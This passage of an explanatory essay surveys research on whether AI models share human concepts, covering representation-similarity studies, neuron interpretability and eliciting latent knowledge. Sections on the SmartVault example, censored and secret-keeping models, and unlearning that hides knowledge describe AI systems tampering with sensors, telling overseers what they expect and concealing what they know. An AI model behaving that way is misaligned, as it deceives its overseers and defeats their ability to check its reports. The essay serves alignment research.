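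The disagreement depends on whether the new circuits contain only skills or also the concepts in which the AI states its goals. Practice at mathematics does little to change a model's concept of happiness, which supports Fiora. But it also does nothing to keep that concept connected to everything else the model learns. If reinforcement learning led to a much better model of brains and societies that used new concepts, the old concept of happiness might have no clear place in it. The AI would then have an ontological crisis, like de Blanc's agent when its corridor turned out to be longer than it had been in the agent's original model.

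Evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar methods of encryption, which suggests that post-training adds little. In another, small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that thinking of the Assistant as a character predicted its behavior as well as before. They consider it plausible that this will continue, but also that it won't, particularly if AIs come to work with genomic data or run hundreds of factories directly, since human writing has few characters who do such things.

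Two commenters describe ways to avoid the question. One, on Bostock's post, suggests building AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, since human text contains plenty of suitable characters, and leaving most of the remaining work on superintelligence to them. The other, on *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, raises the possibility of going back to imitating adult humans. That would restore the conditions of the argument from prediction, but developers would have to give up some of the abilities that reinforcement learning adds.

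### When models learn from other models

The argument's first step also weakens when the training text comes from other AIs. Training a model to predict such text encourages it to learn the latents of the AI that wrote it. If that AI has human concepts, the new model can learn them, but it will also learn the AI's errors. Suppose each generation of models learns from the one before how to classify doubtful cases, and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the tenth generation's classifications will match people's in only 83 percent of the cases. Real errors could accumulate faster or slower, and adding fresh human text in each generation would help to correct them.

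Synthetic text could also improve on what people have written. Fiction contains few characters who are comfortable being switched off, or who can cooperate with thousands of copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues propose adding new stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AIs led to a better-behaved assistant. They also note that each generation of AIs leaves a record that later ones learn from, which may gradually build a stable concept of what an AI assistant is.

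Another commenter on Bostock's post points out that fiction already has good superintelligences, such as those that run the society in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Bostock replies that humans wrote those characters' lines. A model that learned from the novels would learn how a human imagines a superintelligence. The circuits that reinforcement learning builds for a real one may have little in common with that, even though people use the same words for both.

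## How closely measured model concepts match human ones

Experiments can partly settle whether models end up with human concepts. Researchers can't directly compare Anna's concept of happiness with an AI's, so they usually show the same items to two minds and compare which items each treats as alike. The items are nearly always ordinary, such as photographs of objects or captions from Wikipedia.

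### How a similarity score works

A model turns each input into a vector. To compare two models, researchers look at how the inputs relate to one another within each model. Matching the vectors number by number wouldn't be meaningful, because one model may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, in no shared order.

Suppose two models read notes on the same 1,000 hospital patients. For each patient, we list the ten others whose vectors are closest in model A, and do the same for model B. If seven names appear on both lists, that patient scores 0.7. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all patients:

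S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of patients, k is the length of each list, and N_A(i) is the set of patients closest to patient i in model A. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since a list of ten covers about 1 percent of the other patients.

A score near 1 can hide a serious difference. Suppose the two models give the same neighbors for 990 ordinary patients but share none for ten who are under mild sedation. The first model puts those ten near people who are ill, and the second puts them near people who are well. The score is still 0.99, but an AI using the second model would treat sedation as a cure.

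The score also ignores distances. Both models might place "comfortable but lonely" between "thriving" and "miserable", but one might place it close to thriving and the other close to miserable. A hospital deciding whether to spend money on visitors or better beds would then choose differently depending on which model it used.

Other scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), do take amounts into account. CKA makes a table for each model of how similar every item is to every other, then measures roughly how well the two tables correlate. It uses much more information than the neighbor score but is easier to inflate.

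### Models compared with other models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under this hypothesis, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, and a model that gets good enough at either images or text recovers the same structure behind both.

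"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. It also compared vision models given photographs from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the photographs a vision model represented as similar.

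However, the match reached only 0.16, so the models shared between one and two neighbors on lists of ten. With the 1,024 pairs in this kind of test, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it comes from the captions, since longer, more detailed ones gave higher scores.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by judging whether two observations tend to occur close together. Under idealized conditions, training such a model makes the similarity it assigns to a and b equal, up to a constant, to

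log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If red and orange each appear in 10 percent of scenes and appear together in 5 percent, they co-occur five times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 5. These frequencies belong to the world, so a model of images and a model of text should learn the same ones. In a test with colors, the arrangement that came from images, the one that came from text and the one that human vision gives were all roughly alike.

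The proof assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the event, but photographs and sentences don't. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys. A photograph of a quiet patient may also fail to show whether he is content or sedated. In such cases, Huh and colleagues expect two models to match only to the extent that their data share information.

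Even if models converged on which things occur together, that would not be enough for Anna. If wellbeing and high questionnaire scores nearly always occur together in hospital records, models trained on those records could match one another and still all be bad at telling the two apart.

Huh and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. Many researchers deliberately build systems that imitate people, and most systems must run well on the same hardware, so models may converge partly because their makers make similar choices. They also don't expect convergence from systems built for one narrow task, and note that robotics hasn't settled on a shared way to represent the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says nobody agrees on what the models are converging to.

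### How much of the similarity is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of numbers in each vector. If two models assigned d independent random numbers to each of n items, their CKA score would be about d / (n + d). With 1,024 items, that comes to 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. (Real vectors are less random than this, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

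Depth also raises the score. Each layer of a model has its own vectors, and researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph goes with the wrong one, and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they know what score unrelated data would rarely exceed, and they make that score the new zero:

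corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

For example, a CKA score of 0.85 looks impressive, but if the threshold is 0.80, the corrected score is only 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they no longer saw a systematic rise with size. The correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same pattern, although only the larger video models improved. The remaining correlation of 0.45 may leave some room for a weak form of the original claim.

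In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbor score covers small neighborhoods and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole set of items and depends on distances. To separate the two, they built a score that covers the whole set but ignores distances. They link the items within each model, always adding the shortest link that joins two groups not yet connected. Connecting n items takes n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that join the same items in both models.

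More capable models agreed more on this score too, even after the correction for chance. So the agreement isn't limited to close neighbors. It fell when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. They gave each shared connection a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the two models' distances, after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 1, a distance twice as long in one model as in the other still gets a weight of 0.5. At their middle setting of 0.01, a difference of 1 percent gets 0.37, and at the strictest setting of 0.0001 it gets practically nothing.

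The strictest setting therefore requires more precision than anyone would need to translate a value. The middle setting is also demanding, so a low score there is hard to read as evidence of a different concept. Still, scores rose less with model ability as the test got stricter, which supports the conclusion that models agree better on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

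### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange items in nearly the same shape, someone could match the shapes without knowing beforehand which items correspond, just as they could line up two unlabeled maps of the same coastline. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Its method, vec2vec, uses no passage encoded by both models. It learns an adapter for each model and a shared translator, which together map both sets of vectors into a common space.

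In one test it translated vectors from one model, Granite, into those of another, GTR, and then searched thousands of passages for the right one, which came first 99 percent of the time. Without translation, the right passage ranked about 4,169th on average. For a third model, GTE, the translation was right 95 percent of the time.

vec2vec does very well at the kind of task de Blanc set, on a much larger scale than a corridor of five squares. Gröger and colleagues found that models don't agree on distances, but they compared models of images with models of text. The models vec2vec connects all read text, so their arrangements probably have more in common to begin with, which may explain the different results.

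Anna also needs to know which part of a vector, if any, represents her friend's happiness, and the result doesn't show this. Translation only matches one model's vector for a passage to the other model's vector for it. A passage about a forged cheerful letter could translate perfectly even if both models inferred from the letter that he was happy.

Model stitching is a more demanding test, because the second model has to use what it gets from the first. Researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection. Huh and colleagues describe work in which a single linear connection let a language model answer questions about images from a vision model's vectors. Keeping the connection simple matters because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map could find almost anything in almost any network.

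All of these tests use fixed items. An AI that acts for Anna also has to predict the effects of its actions, and two models could group photographs of hospital wards the same way but predict different effects of a new drug on the patients. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) considers models that predict the effects of actions and describes the extension to such models as largely unexplored.

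### Models compared with people

Asking people which of three things is the odd one out can show which concepts they see as similar, even though they can't report their concepts as vectors. Shown a violin, a guitar and a lemon, nearly everyone picks the lemon, which suggests that they see the violin and the guitar as similar. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) put such questions to a text-only model and to models that also take images, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects.

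The objects allow more than a billion combinations of three, too many to ask about, so the researchers fitted 66 numbers to each object to predict the answers. Earlier studies had used the same method on people's answers. Many of the 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or food, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments.

This is good evidence that models share people's broad groupings of everyday objects. But the concepts can all be shown in a photograph, and the dimensions describe the models' answers. The models might not use those dimensions for anything else. A model could pick the same odd one out as people do because it has read a great deal about violins and lemons. In the earlier table's terms, it would then have a model of how people use the concepts.

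Members of a category also differ in how typical they are. People recognize a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' vectors formed broad categories that matched human ones well but reflected typicality only weakly. By the researchers' measures, models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, while people keep distinctions that a more compact scheme would drop.

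That matters more for wellbeing than for birds, because hard decisions are mostly about untypical cases. Everyone agrees that a healthy woman laughing with her friends is doing well, but the sedated patient is an untypical case, as the penguin is among birds. The comparison as first published has a weakness, because it used the vectors that models start from, before the surrounding words are taken into account, and a model may compute typicality later.

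### Brains and dead salmon

Brain recordings allow a comparison that doesn't depend on what people say. Researchers scan volunteers' brains while they look at pictures, then check whether pictures that produce similar brain activity also produce similar vectors. Du and colleagues found strong agreement in several regions, including areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

If the Platonic hypothesis is right that brains and models both approach the structure of reality, then whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests this for factors such as a model's size, its ability and whether it learned from images as well as text. The test is fair, but a positive result would also have a simpler explanation, since people wrote the text and took the photographs that the models learned from.

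These studies can go wrong in the same way as comparisons between models. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had checked so many spots that some matched by chance, and the usual analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as a warning for AI research, because several popular methods for explaining networks give plausible explanations even for a network full of random numbers, which has learned nothing.

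Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that changing the similarity measure can profoundly change which models appear most like the brain. Even if a model matched a brain area that responds to faces, that would be weak evidence about its concept of happiness, because a smiling face and a happy person are different things.

### Defining a concept and using it

An AI that helps Anna has to apply concepts as well as group examples of them. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can do both, and warned that exams designed for people may not suit models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch all the usual misunderstandings. When a model passes such a test but still has the concept wrong, they call this a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

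In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said so. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize that the word didn't rhyme would be unlikely to choose it.

The full test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed about 40 percent of the time to write or edit an example of the concept. The researchers also had models produce an example and then judge it. The models often disagreed with their own work, so some failures reflect an inconsistent concept rather than a consistent but wrong one.

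Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the best current models are far more reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly on every repeated try for only 86 percent of families. For the worst model, the gap between sometimes succeeding and always succeeding was 80 percentage points.

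These rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in early runs. The rates also measure reliability rather than similarity of concepts. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and misjudging where steam rises in a photograph isn't evidence that a model's concept of steam is unusual.

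Given several tries, the top five models could succeed on every family. A model with a wrong concept should keep failing wherever its concept differs from ours, however many times it tries. Because their failures are only occasional, the best recent models probably have workable concepts for most of these tasks but apply them unreliably. It would be rash to extend this conclusion to wellbeing, because the test needs questions with an answer that everyone accepts.

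### What single neurons respond to

Researchers can also look for a part of the model that stands for one concept. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a unit that outputs one number. For years most researchers thought neurons were poor candidates. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share a neuron.

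Opinion began to shift in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations based on neurons could be as compact as ones that first use a second network to separate the concepts. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the old evidence for packing had been misread. Neurons have a positive and a negative side, which can respond to different things. In early checks of one open language model, about 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent were not yet understood.

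Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to the way neurons' concepts grow during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on how much of the weak activity one counts and what one considers a single thing.

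In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on another model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a separate model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text rarely mentions a specific topic such as Colorado, so even a vague description would do well. It would be much harder to tell a contented patient from a sedated one.

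The agents could also use a neuron's description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. This is one of the few tests here that go beyond ordinary inputs. It shows that the neuron responds strongly to what the description names, but something quite different might activate it just as much, and a test that starts from the description would be unlikely to find it.

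Neurons correspond even more closely to single concepts when judged by what they do rather than by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or less. Their main example is a neuron that makes the name "John" more likely both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

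That neuron has one clear function, but the function isn't a concept of any person or thing, so a neuron can be easy to interpret without matching a human concept. Shone and Dunlap also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, though most of them are related to the fact. A model may have one neuron for smiles and another for good news from a doctor, and a researcher could understand both without knowing how the model combines them to judge whether a patient is well.

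inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its predictions are to stay nearly as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, which inneratom-ai had yet to test. It does mean that a researcher who understood every neuron would have more of them to put together in a larger model.

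Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people took up this research partly to predict harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text can be accurate for all of that text and still be wrong about those situations.

### Harm, honesty and wellbeing

Most of the evidence so far is about violins, captions and rhyme schemes, and there is little about the concepts people care about most. Many tests measure whether a model behaves well, but a model could behave well even if its concepts differ from human ones.

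In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that seemed to be about harmful content and used them to detect harmful text, without training anything on labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on human labels. So parts of these models follow something close to what people label as harmful.

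Harmful text is a narrower concept than harm. A message that explains how to make a poison is harmful text even if nobody acts on it. A cheerful report that hides a patient's decline may contain no harmful wording, and if the people who labeled the report missed the decline, a neuron that matched their labels would also fail to detect it.

The same work gives a reason not to rely on behavior alone, which is that a model can act as if it lacks knowledge it still has. Shone and Dunlap tested training methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models in the Deep Value Benchmark may have had a concept of harm that they usually failed to apply.

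A more informative experiment on honesty and wellbeing would start with cases where the usual signs conflict. Researchers could ask people and models to judge a sedated patient who reports feeling wonderful, a grieving man who wouldn't want a pill to end his grief, and a woman whose missing friend is happy but whose letters from him are forged. They could then look for a variable inside the model that matches people's considered answers, and change it to see whether the model's plans also change. People would disagree about some of these cases, so the researchers would have to report that disagreement instead of scoring every model against a single right answer.

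## Training an AI to report what it knows in human terms

Researchers could train an AI to answer questions about what it knows, instead of searching its internals for a human concept. Anna could then ask the AI whether her friend is happy without knowing which of its variables hold the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why ordinary training might not produce honest answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

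### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's main part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look perfect, so the search would be maximizing estimated value rather than actual value. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor had to compute that the diamond would be gone, so its internal variables must contain that information in some form.

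Engineers could therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If it answered honestly, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the plan worked. But engineers can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so they have to hope it stays honest in harder cases.

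### Two reporters that fit the same answers

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training.

1. A person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.
2. The direct translator finds the points that contain diamond, checks where they are, and sets the person's variable to match. It is a translation map from the predictor's model to the person's.
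3. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.
4. In every training case, people can tell what happened, so what they believe is true. Both reporters answer every question correctly, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either.
5. Later, a stronger AI finds a way to tamper with the camera that nobody could detect. Now the two reporters disagree.

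| What happens | What people would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is in the room | In the room | In the room |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake | It is in the room | Gone | In the room |

If the people labeling the training data make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator doesn't, so training favors the simulator. Yudkowsky's strawberry trainer had the same problem when she labeled a scarf as a strawberry.

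### Why simplicity may select the wrong reporter

Engineers often penalize complexity to choose between explanations that fit equally well. This seems to favor the translator, which only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a large enough predictor could reverse this. The simulator's length depends on the human model, so it stays the same however sophisticated the predictor becomes, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's terms get further from ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 50 pages. If the predictor models the world as solid objects, the translator might take 5 pages. If it models the world as quantum fields, the translator might take 500, because it needs rules for getting from fields to atoms and from atoms to "the diamond".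 In that second case, a penalty on length would select the simulator.

They don't think an AI is very likely to model everything as physics. They worry more about networks whose inner workings are too messy to describe briefly. Training the predictor on human text could also make the simulator easier to implement, because the predictor would already contain a model of what people believe, which the simulator could reuse.

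Penalizing computing time looks more promising, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the footage again. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, looking things up could take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this objection less decisive than their others, because the simulator might still be slower if the training cases were hard enough to reason about.

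### Remedies and counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail.

**Better-informed labels.** A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while the viewers check three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewers gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred gets it right. Even that reporter would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

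**A better human model.** People could adopt the best world model that a computer search can find and use it to label the cases. The breaker replies that this model might not contain diamonds or robbers, a problem called ontology mismatch. People could then use the model to predict the footage perfectly and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there.

**Penalizing late information.** Engineers could penalize a reporter for relying on the predictor's final results, but this would not always favor the translator. The predictor works out the footage last. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the footage. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and decides later whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is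 safe, so a reporter that says "yes" at that point would answer before the translator.

The breaker's situations only have to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards. The counterexamples therefore show that none of the proposed remedies is guaranteed to work, but not what training would usually produce. Christiano estimated that there was about a 50 percent chance that some method could meet the standard.

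### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid copying human mistakes is to use no human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. The model reads each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If the probe gives these versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, training minimizes

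(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probes answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but didn't lower the probe's.

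However, many things besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the best possible total, zero, by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when the feature is present, and reverses them when it is absent.

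In practice, the probes found whatever was most prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews, the probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert named Alice, the probes made the human simulator's mistake and reported her opinion instead of what the review said.

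Later methods do much better on standard tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) describes one that does about as well as training on human labels, even for questions about common misconceptions. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that no method tested was reliable when another feature of the data was more prominent than truth. Given statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

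### Probes on models that give wrong answers

Labels for easy cases might be enough if a probe trained on them also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the wrong rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

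Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In training, the correct answer was always the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned to track either. The best probes mostly learned the correct answer. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one. Probes that had learned Bob's errors averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 0.87. The best method closed 75 percent of this gap, for a score of about 0.79, while contrast-consistent search closed 54 percent. They also built a detector that learned only what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, so a detector like this might alert the vault's owners to something unusual without identifying what it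 was.

This is encouraging, but the probes had very little to translate into human terms, because the models had learned the right answers during the same training as the wrong ones and the questions used human concepts such as addition.

Probes have since become more accurate. *Social Priors* (2026) found one direction in the activations of the model Qwen3-32B that separated true statements from false ones, and applied it unchanged to 15 retrained versions, with scores from 0.94 to 1.00. But with the threshold set to accept only 1 percent of false statements, the probe typically accepted just half of the true ones. An owner who wanted to be that sure the diamond was safe would have to reject many good plans.

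A probe can also track something that merely correlates with truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail even when another simple probe would have worked. If every training example comes from a model giving the answer its instructions prescribe, the data can't separate truth from the prescribed answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a probe at the start of conversations with a smaller Qwen model. The probe's later readings moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user replied, although the facts hadn't changed.

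*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that the direction for truth is nearly at right angles to the direction for what people in a past era believed. A probe might therefore be able to distinguish what the villager of 1700 believed about bad air from what really causes fevers. The paper cautions that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than what the model believes.

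### Knowledge that a model withholds

Some models give false answers even though they have the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. On 90 questions, two Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly.

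One of the best ways to get truthful answers was to have the model continue a document in which an unbiased AI was about to answer. Giving it examples of truthful answers also worked, as did training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. To detect false answers, Casademunt and colleagues asked the same model whether its answers were true, which worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated facts were about as accurate and took less compute. No method got rid of all the false answers.

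*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the first words of a model's reply and letting it continue revealed the secret more often than methods that used the activations, so reading a model's internals isn't always the best approach.

These results show that a model's ordinary answers can differ greatly from what it has learned, and that fairly simple methods can recover much of the missing information. But the models had learned about Tiananmen from human writing, so the information was already in human terms. The vault's predictor might contain information about an attack that no human has ever described.

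### Describing activations in English

The closest modern equivalents of the reporter are language models that read another model's activations and describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models to answer questions about activations and found that they also worked in situations unlike those in training. But like the vault's reporter, they have to learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can even make them worse, because oracles trained on the activations of models hiding a secret word could develop a blind spot for the concept they were supposed to reveal.

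*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train without known answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the paragraph has to carry information about the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

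The descriptions helped the researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In a separate test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and converted the edited description back into activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

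The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the text for a king, but they had no similar way to check what the model believed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because it could still accurately describe the model's computation.

A further difficulty for the pointers problem is that the model that rebuilds the activation is a copy of the one that produced it. If the description says that a patient is "well", accurate rebuilding shows that the copy interprets the word in a way that fits the original's activations, but not that a doctor would interpret it the same way. If the AI had a concept with no English name, both copies could use the nearest English word for it, and the rebuilding would still be accurate. The researchers start the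 training from ordinary summaries and penalize drift, which keeps the text readable but can't rule this out.

### Whether a guaranteed method would have to know too much

The LessWrong post *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that if a method could turn labels for easy cases into a perfectly trustworthy reporter, it could do so much that we should be suspicious of it.

1. The method is safe, meaning that its reporter never says "yes" when the right answer is "no".
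2. It also generalizes. Whatever set of labeled cases it starts from, its reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside that set.
3. That answer must be correct, so people can add it to the labels and run the method again.
4. If the method can always go further, it stops only when it has covered every case. Some of these cases will be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.
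5. How people revise a concept depends on what they care about. But the original labels were about plain facts, such as whether a diamond was in a vault, so it is unclear where the method could have learned what people care about.

The post illustrates the last step with a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. If the owner had only asked whether the dog would be healthy, a reporter that extended "healthy" from ordinary cases might have answered "yes". Mirroring a diamond in the same way would be harmless. The geometric change is identical, but people want different things from dogs and diamonds.

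The authors acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility, and commenters found several gaps. A method could go further each round without ever reaching the strange cases. In classifying essays, for example, each round might add only essays with one more blank space at the end. Another objection is that labels the method itself produces contain no new evidence. The authors accept this, but answer that the rounds might be steps in working out what the original labels already implied, which leaves open how much those labels imply.

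Much of the puzzle also comes from requiring certainty. If each new label were only 99 percent reliable and the errors were independent, confidence that all the labels in a chain of 70 were correct would fall to about one half. A reporter that became less confident as it moved away from the human labels would avoid the paradox, and one of the authors approved of this answer.

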